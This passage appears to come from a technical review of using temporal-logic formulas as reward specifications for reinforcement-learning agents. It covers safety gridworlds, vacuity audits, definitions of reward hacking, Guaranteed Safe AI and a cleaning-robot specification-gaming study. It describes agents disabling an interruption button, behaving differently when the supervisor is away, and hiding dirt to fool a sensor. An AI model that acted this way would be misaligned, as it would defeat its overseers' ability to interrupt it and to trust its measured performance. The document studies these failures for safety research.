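| Safe Interruptibility: F goal ∧ G ¬button | 0 in 47 of 50 seeds | 0.5 in all 50 | 0.5 in all 50 |
| Absent Supervisor: F goal ∧ G(absent → ¬punishment) | 0.5 in all 50 | 0.5 in all 50 | 1 in all 50 |
| Whisky and Gold: F goal ∧ G ¬whisky | 1 in 27 of 50 | 1 in all 50 | 1 in all 50 |

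In Safe Interruptibility, agents trained on the task reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 seeds, while those trained on the formula-based rewards did so in none. No policy can satisfy this formula with a probability above 0.5, because an interrupted agent does not reach the goal. An interruption therefore still counts as a failure under the formula, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. If the warehouse had a second route that avoided the tile, the best policy for the formula would take it.

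In Absent Supervisor, the task reward gave agents no reason to do better than 0.5, since the shortcut earns more reward whenever the supervisor is away. With the sparse reward, the optimal policy reaches 1, but none of the 50 agents learned it. Shaping the reward enabled agents to learn it, and in two larger grids only agents with the shaped reward ever learned a satisfying policy. In Whisky and Gold, the task reward alone was enough once the agents trained for longer.

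The formula for Absent Supervisor also has a gap, because it forbids the shortcut only when the supervisor is away. An agent that takes the shortcut in front of the supervisor and the long route in private satisfies it with probability 1, and neither formula-based reward includes the 30-point penalty. A perfect score therefore doesn't establish that an agent behaves the same with and without the supervisor, which the environment was built to test. The formula G ¬punishment would forbid the shortcut in both cases.

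All three formulas refer to a hazard known in advance. Bacchiani knew about the button, the supervisor and the whisky from the published environments and defined propositions for them, while the agents with the task reward received no comparable information. The results show that a formula can rule out an exploit its author already knows about. Leike and colleagues wanted methods that would work across many environments, and they thought that listing every safety constraint by hand was laborious and brittle.

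An agent can also behave safely for a reason that no trace reveals. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models on text versions of the gridworlds without telling them the goal. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best safety score on Safe Interruptibility, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. When the environment stopped it on the tile, it concluded that it had picked the item up. An audit based on traces could not distinguish this model from one that understood the tile and accepted the interruption, although the two might behave differently if the tile had another symbol.

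### Why deleting a clause and retraining can mislead

The vacuity score describes finished runs. A designer may also want to know whether a clause affected training, for example whether the office robot would have taken the long route without G ¬vase. Bacchiani proves that deleting the clause, training again and comparing the policies can fail to show this.

Let φ_strong be the original formula and φ_weak the weakened one, so that every run satisfying φ_strong also satisfies φ_weak. The theorem states that if some policy satisfies φ_strong with probability 1, that policy is optimal for both formulas, under the sparse reward and under the shaped one. The proof is short:

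1. The expected sparse reward is proportional to the satisfaction probability, so any policy that reaches 1 is optimal.
2. A policy that satisfies φ_strong with probability 1 also satisfies φ_weak with probability 1, so it is optimal for φ_weak too.
3. With shaping, only the potentials at the start and the end of a run remain. The final potential has one value for successful runs and a lower one for failures, so the expected return is c + k × (satisfaction probability), where k is positive, and the same policies are optimal.

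The long route satisfies φ with probability 1, so it remains optimal after the designer deletes G ¬vase. The retrained robot may therefore still take it even if the clause influenced the original training. If the robot switches to the short route, this may be chance, because both routes are equally good under the weaker formula when there is no discounting. A consistent difference over many seeds would be better evidence that the change affected training. Even then, deleting a clause also changes the automaton, and so the states the learner distinguishes, which can lead it to a different optimal policy.

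The theorem does not apply if no policy can satisfy the original formula with certainty. In Safe Interruptibility, deleting G ¬button raises the maximum satisfaction probability from 0.5 to 1, and only a policy that presses the button can reach 1. The two formulas therefore have different optimal policies, so retraining can reveal what the clause does.

Before running such an experiment, Bacchiani checks whether the weakened formula has become always true or always false, whether weakening some other part gives the same result (a collision), and whether the two formulas are equivalent in the environment at hand. An audit checked 173 published specifications, 149 from DeepLTL and 24 from work on reward machines, using the formulas alone and without training any agents. The specifications contain 4,526 places where a tester could make a replacement. Of these, 3,482 had collisions and 1,297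 were root-necessary, with some in both groups. Only 631, or 14 percent, passed all the checks.

These figures probably overstate the danger. In G ¬vase, replacing *vase* with "false" is equivalent to replacing the entire clause with "true", since both remove the prohibition. A tester therefore cannot tell which of the two parts caused an effect, but this hardly matters when one part contains the other.

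Bacchiani also ran a comparison that the theorem does not cover. One formula required the FrozenLake agent to visit *act* and the other forbade it, so no policy could be optimal for both. With 50 seeds per formula, every agent learned to do what its formula required, and the two groups visited clearly different cells. This confirms that the measurement can detect an effect of training, although opposite instructions make the effect easy to detect.

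### Acting on the results

The method has so far appeared in one preprint, which tested it on small environments with tabular learners. These learners store a separate value for each state, action and time step, so Bacchiani could compare every policy with the exact optimum. Only FrozenLake showed a matched excess. On a larger system, a tester can estimate the vacuity score by sampling. If 180 of 200 successful runs satisfy the stricter formula, the score is about 0.9, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.86 to 0.94. The environmental floor is harder to estimate because it depends on every possible policy, but one policy that succeeds and regularly exercises the clause shows that the floor is low.

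Bacchiani recommends a different response to each result:

| Result | What the designer should do |
|---|---|
| Equally successful policies differ in vacuity according to their training reward | Test situations that trigger the clause before deployment, and prefer a policy that exercises it |
| The clause has the same role under every reward | Record this as a property of the environment and do not credit the training |
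| Policies differ in vacuity, but not according to their reward | Report the variation without attributing it to the reward |
| The task reward and the formula favour different policies | Revise the reward, the formula or the required satisfaction probability before comparing vacuity |
| A satisfying policy exists, but some training methods do not reliably find it | Change the reward, exploration or training time before calling the formula infeasible |
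| Weakening the clause does not give a valid comparison | Use a checked alternative, such as two formulas that no policy can satisfy together |

Preferring the less vacuous policy is risky when the trigger is harmful. Under G(spill → F mopped), a robot that never spills coffee has a vacuity score of 1 for *mopped*, while a robot that spills some on every run and wipes it up has a score of 0. A designer who retrained the robot to lower the score would teach it to spill coffee. The tester should instead start some runs with coffee already on the floor and the automaton in the matching state. This test is also worth running in cases like Taxi, where no trained policy triggered the clause, because a change in the environment could trigger it after deployment.

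## Whether misspecification is reduced or moved into the propositions

An audit can establish that a policy satisfies its formula and that every clause contributed to that result, but not that *delivered*, *consent* or *harm* is true when the designer would say so. Advocates of formulas argue that an explicit task description leaves less room for error. Critics reply that the error remains in the propositions or in the model of the environment, where logic alone cannot reveal it.

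### The case for explicit norms

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue against teaching machines ethics through inverse reinforcement learning alone. One objection is that the learner copies bad behaviour as readily as good. In their example, a trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent, and a shoplifter who gets caught loses 100. Buying earns 30, while stealing earns 60 minus 100 times the probability of getting caught, so an agent that maximises reward steals whenever that probability is below about 0.3. A second agent that infers its reward from the first one's behaviour will learn to steal too. A norm such as "never leave with an item you haven't paid for" forbids theft however small the risk of getting caught. A manager can also read the norm, correct it and check whether the agent followed it.

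Their other technical argument concerns memory and uses an environment with three states, which we can picture as a coffee machine, a hallway and an office. A robot that enters the hallway from the machine must go on to the office, and one that enters it from the office must go back to the machine, so the right action in the hallway alternates. But any reward on single transitions has an optimal policy that takes the same action on every visit to the hallway, so no such reward can enforce the norms. Arnold and colleagues say that a policy of this kind fails half the time. Their example is stronger than that, because failing half the time is the best a robot can do by tossing a coin in the hallway, while a robot that always turns the same way fails on every visit except possibly the first.

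However, the example supports a narrower conclusion than the one about theft. An ordinary reward can enforce both norms if one extra bit of memory records where the robot came from, and an automaton or a reward machine supplies that bit. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that splitting states in this way would help, but point out that something other than inverse reinforcement learning has to do the splitting. The example has no bearing on whether *office* is true in the right places.

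They also concede that hand-coding all of morality would be intractable. They propose a hybrid in which an agent learns norms from instruction and observation, stores them as formulas, and maximises its reward only among the actions that best satisfy the norms.

### Specifying the absence of catastrophe

In *A list of core AI safety problems*, David Dalrymple proposes that designers of very capable AI systems should specify the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few bounded tasks such as supplying clean water, rather than try to formalise human values. The score would depend on the whole course of events, and it would stop rising once the probability of success reached a reasonable level, such as 98 percent. Without this cap, a system could always raise the probability a little further by gaining more power. Subramani and colleagues proved that maximising a satisfaction probability always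 rewards making it higher, so a formula alone cannot supply the cap, which has to be part of the planner.

People would check the specification and the concepts it uses instead of the plan, which may be too complex for them to follow. Dalrymple adds that the absence of a catastrophe is hard to specify. He thinks the difficulty lies mainly in connecting high-level human concepts to the physical mechanisms through which an AI system can act. This report calls that connection the labelling function. He hopes that AI systems of roughly human ability can do much of the work of formalising it.

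*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea into a general framework with three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it does. The paper ranks specifications from 0 to 7. Level 3 covers hand-written rules for limited properties. At level 4, the designer writes the formula in logic but uses neural networks to recognise human concepts. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context.

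The best-funded attempt to put this into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple launched. Ammann (2026) reports in the programme's current thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that it cancelled its machine-learning part and moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. ARIA (2025) had explained in an interview that it expected many of the capabilities it had planned to fund to arrive soon anyway. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Specifications may be claims in probabilistic temporal logic or limits on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Ammann writes that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the programme funds tools to help people audit them.

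*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a contributor to the 2024 paper, names two critiques as the most substantive. In the first, a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework has "just moved [the safety problem] around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. The second, Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, urges extreme scepticism about claims that such methods will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

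Dalrymple and colleagues answer the first objection by noting that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. A designer can then calculate how much model error weakens a safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 0.90 for 100 steps but only 0.37 for 1,000. The calculation is useful, but it requires knowing ε, and a capable optimiser may seek out the states in which the model is wrong.

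### What remains inside a proposition

The safety formula G ¬harm specifies little until "harm" is defined. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate, because people disagree about borderline cases, and whether a piece of advice harms somebody may depend on many facts that nobody has modelled. Forbidding advice that the AI system *believes* to be harmful only replaces this problem with the problem of reading beliefs out of a neural network. A measurable proxy for harm may match people's judgement in normal situations but diverge from it when an agent optimises the proxy. Dalrymple and colleagues' own example specification for a household robot lists "ensuring no harm comes to humans" alongside cleaning rooms and bringing things.

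Kasenberg and colleagues' norm for a care robot makes care depend on the patient's last consent signal, which gets most of the timing right. But the proposition *given* records only that the patient signalled consent. A patient may nod while half asleep, after misunderstanding the question, or out of fear of refusing, and the formula permits care in all three cases. A robot rewarded for giving care could learn to ask when patients are drowsy.

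Arnold and Scheutz (2023) argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that the spirit of a norm often eludes rigid interpretation, and that an agent needs common-sense inference as well as learning from data to grasp it. Suppose the office robot must never enter the meeting room during a meeting. It could obey this rule while beeping at the open door, and it would also stay outside if someone in the room collapsed and needed the first-aid kit it was carrying. A designer can add a proposition for noise and an exception for emergencies, but *emergency* then raises the same question as *harm*. Arnold and Scheutz also regard purely data-driven methods such as reinforcement learning as inadequate here, so their article does not support going back to rewards.

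A reader commenting on Dalrymple's list raises a harder case, in which AI-generated persuasion drives people effectively insane. The reader argues that to recognise this, a specification would have to distinguish good arguments from manipulative ones, which may require a complete account of human values. Dalrymple replies that the powerful system would output only a controller and a proof that the controller satisfies the formula, so it would never argue with anyone about values. People would settle the normative questions beforehand, with help from weaker AI systems. He also proposes to penalise departures from how events would have gone without the AI, which should discourage propaganda. These measures would make it harder for the system to talk people into a bad formula. But almost anything a controller does will influence what people think, and the designers still have to say which influence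 is acceptable.

### When smaller propositions help

Defenders of formulas can accept all this and still claim an improvement. A proposition is smaller than a task, so it is easier to define. Designers can also test it separately and reuse it in other formulas. In gripper experiments by Li, Klassen and colleagues, separately learned propositions beat a learned reward for the whole task, which is some evidence for this claim.

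How far the argument goes depends on what the proposition refers to.

| Proposition | What decides whether it is true | Can a tester check it from one moment? |
|---|---|---|
| *office* | The robot's position | Yes |
| *vase* | The condition of one object | Yes |
| *consent given* | What the patient understood, and under what pressure | Only the signal |
| *harm* | Later effects, compared with what would have happened otherwise | No |

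A tester can check the first two with an independent camera or a person on the spot. Checking *harm* requires a forecast and a comparison with events that never took place, so the proposition contains a planning problem of its own. Splitting it into smaller propositions, such as *burn*, *fall* and *wrong medicine*, makes each part testable. But the list may be incomplete, and each added proposition is another chance for a wrong label. If a formula uses 20 propositions and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a wrong label during a run, about 18 percent of runs will contain at least one wrong label.

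A designer can reuse the definition of *delivered* in a new formula but has to test its detector again, because the robot will go to different places under the new formula. Any flaw in the detector also affects every formula that uses it.

The designer can sometimes avoid a difficult concept by writing specifications for the whole system, which Dalrymple and colleagues recommend where possible. Nobody can define formally what it means for a car's camera software to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but "the car does not hit anyone" refers to positions and speeds. They also list devices with simple requirements, such as a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Cybersecurity has many such requirements, because most of the relevant facts are states of a computer. ARIA's stated reasons for starting with cybersecurity are urgency and the potential for progress, but the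 choice also suits a method that depends on precise propositions. Success there would be weak evidence that the method could handle a concept like *harm* in a home.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect better AI to help with the harder concepts too, by suggesting specifications, criticising them and finding cases on which two candidates differ. The near-miss comparison did the last of these for the office formula. But an AI system that writes specifications can game its own task. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains language models to write specifications for computer programs, has to give zero reward to empty ones such as "ensures true". A verifier accepts these easily, so they can otherwise score higher than a serious attempt that fails verification.

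### Testing the claim with a definition of hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that makes part of the dispute precise. Two reward functions with expected returns J₁ and J₂ are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ improves the first score and worsens the second. The definition also applies to formulas if J₁ is the probability of satisfying the written formula φ and J₂ is the probability of satisfying the intended formula ψ.

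Their cleaning robot shows one difference between rewards and formulas. The owner values three rooms equally, but the robot gets a reward only for the attic. The reward is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. Now suppose the written formula is F attic, the intended one is F attic ∧ F bedroom ∧ F kitchen, and actions have deterministic outcomes. For the formulas to rank two deterministic policies in opposite orders, some run would have to satisfy the intended formula and violate the written one, which is impossible. The pair is therefore unhackable for deterministic policies. But unhackability allows ties, so the written formula can still rank a robot that cleans only the attic equal to one that cleans all three rooms, although only the second satisfies the intended formula.

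With random choices, even this advantage disappears. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. Their theorem covers rewards on single transitions, but a short argument gives the same result for formulas, provided the robot may choose between policies at random at the start and remember its choice:

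1. Plot each policy as a point, with its probability of satisfying φ on the horizontal axis and of satisfying ψ on the vertical axis.
2. A robot that follows one policy with probability λ and another otherwise has a point on the straight line between theirs, so the set of all points is convex.
3. If the set has any area, it contains two points one of which lies further right and lower than the other, which is a reversal.
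4. Without a reversal, all the points therefore lie on one line that does not fall. If the line rises, φ and ψ rank all policies identically. If it is flat or vertical, one of the formulas has the same probability under every policy.

The theorem therefore still applies when a formula replaces the reward. Almost any difference between the written and the intended formula that matters in the environment makes the pair hackable. This is less serious than it sounds, because a pair counts as hackable if the formulas rank just two policies in opposite orders, even policies that no learner would find. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict for this reason, and stress that a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking.

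Entailment gives a designer a more practical guarantee. If every run that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ, then every policy is at least as likely to satisfy ψ as φ, and a policy certain to satisfy φ is certain to satisfy ψ. When neither of two policies is certain to satisfy φ, the one more likely to satisfy it can still be less likely to satisfy ψ. For example, suppose the designer forbids the robot to enter the meeting room but objects only to its interrupting a meeting. Policy 1 uses a narrow corridor and often gets stuck. Policy 2 uses the lobby and, when the lobby is crowded, cuts through the meeting room, which is nearly always empty.

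| Policy | Satisfies the written formula | Satisfies the intended formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1, corridor | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2, lobby | 0.5 | 0.95 |

A planner that maximises the first column picks policy 1, and the rate of real failures rises from 5 to 40 percent. But entailment limits the loss, because if the chosen policy satisfies φ with probability 1 − ε, no other policy can be better by more than ε under ψ. Here ε is 0.4 and the actual loss is 0.35.

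Laidlaw and colleagues propose a less strict definition of hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy is hackable if optimising it leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earns. Under this definition, whether policy 1 counts as hacking depends on what the office did before. It would count if the robot used to take the lobby, but not if an older robot succeeded in only 30 percent of runs.

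Even with imperfect detectors, designers can aim for entailment, meaning that every run that satisfies the office formula according to the detectors also satisfies it in reality. This holds if the detectors for goals give no false positives and those for prohibited events give no false negatives. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly discuss conservative predicates, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety. However, a *vase* detector that fires at every loud noise lowers the highest probability with which any policy can satisfy the formula, which weakens the guarantee.

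A missing requirement has the opposite effect because the intended formula ψ now entails the written formula φ. A policy can then satisfy φ with probability 1 and ψ with probability 0, as when the robot knocks over the lamp on every run. A designer who has overlooked the lamp cannot tell from φ alone that φ does not entail ψ. Omissions were the most common error in Newcomb and Ochoa's test of language models.

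### Penalising known exploits

A designer can also keep an imperfect reward and penalise ways of abusing it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests this on a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one unit at a time, or hide it under a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so it counts covered cells as clean. The true score counts deliveries to the bin.

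One agent learned from the sensor alone, with potential-based shaping to speed up learning. The other also lost 2 points each time it covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the end.

| Final policy | Sensor score | Deliveries (of 4) | Cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reward only | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| With penalties | 23 | 2 | 0 |

The sensor scores are identical, so a designer who looked only at them would see no difference. Osei also proves that the rise in the sensor score always equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events. If a designer enforces a limit of K such events per episode, the number of deliveries can fall short of the rise by at most K.

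Some of the figures need correcting. Osei writes that the second agent abandoned no dirt, but the paper's count for it lists one penalised event and no covering, so the robot must have ended the episode with dirt on board. The first agent's count is also inconsistent, because a sensor score of 23 means that three dirty cells no longer looked dirty, but the check of the identity shows a rise of only two.

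The penalties alone also do not explain the second agent's better performance. It trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true performance fell back towards that of the first agent even though the penalties still applied. Both agents were trained and tested on a single layout.

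As a rival to temporal logic, the method is closer than it looks. A run avoids all penalties exactly when it satisfies

G ¬cover ∧ G(pickup → F delivered).

An idle robot also satisfies this formula, so the sensor reward is still necessary. Whether the designer writes penalties or a formula, somebody has to know about the rug beforehand and detect its use. If the robot could also push dirt under the sofa, neither the penalties nor the formula would cover this, and Osei's identity would no longer hold.

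### The missing comparison

Bacchiani's Safe Interruptibility result is the most direct evidence that formulas reduce gaming, but it comes from an equally small grid, and its formula included the button from the start. Beyond small grids, no published experiment appears to compare how often agents with formulas and agents with hand-written rewards game their objectives on the same task.

Such an experiment would need two groups of designers with the same brief and the same detectors, since better detectors could improve one group's results whether or not formulas help. The researchers would measure success independently and include some hazards that the brief doesn't mention. If formulas only move the error into the propositions, they should help with hazards for which somebody defined a proposition and make no difference for the others, such as the lamp.
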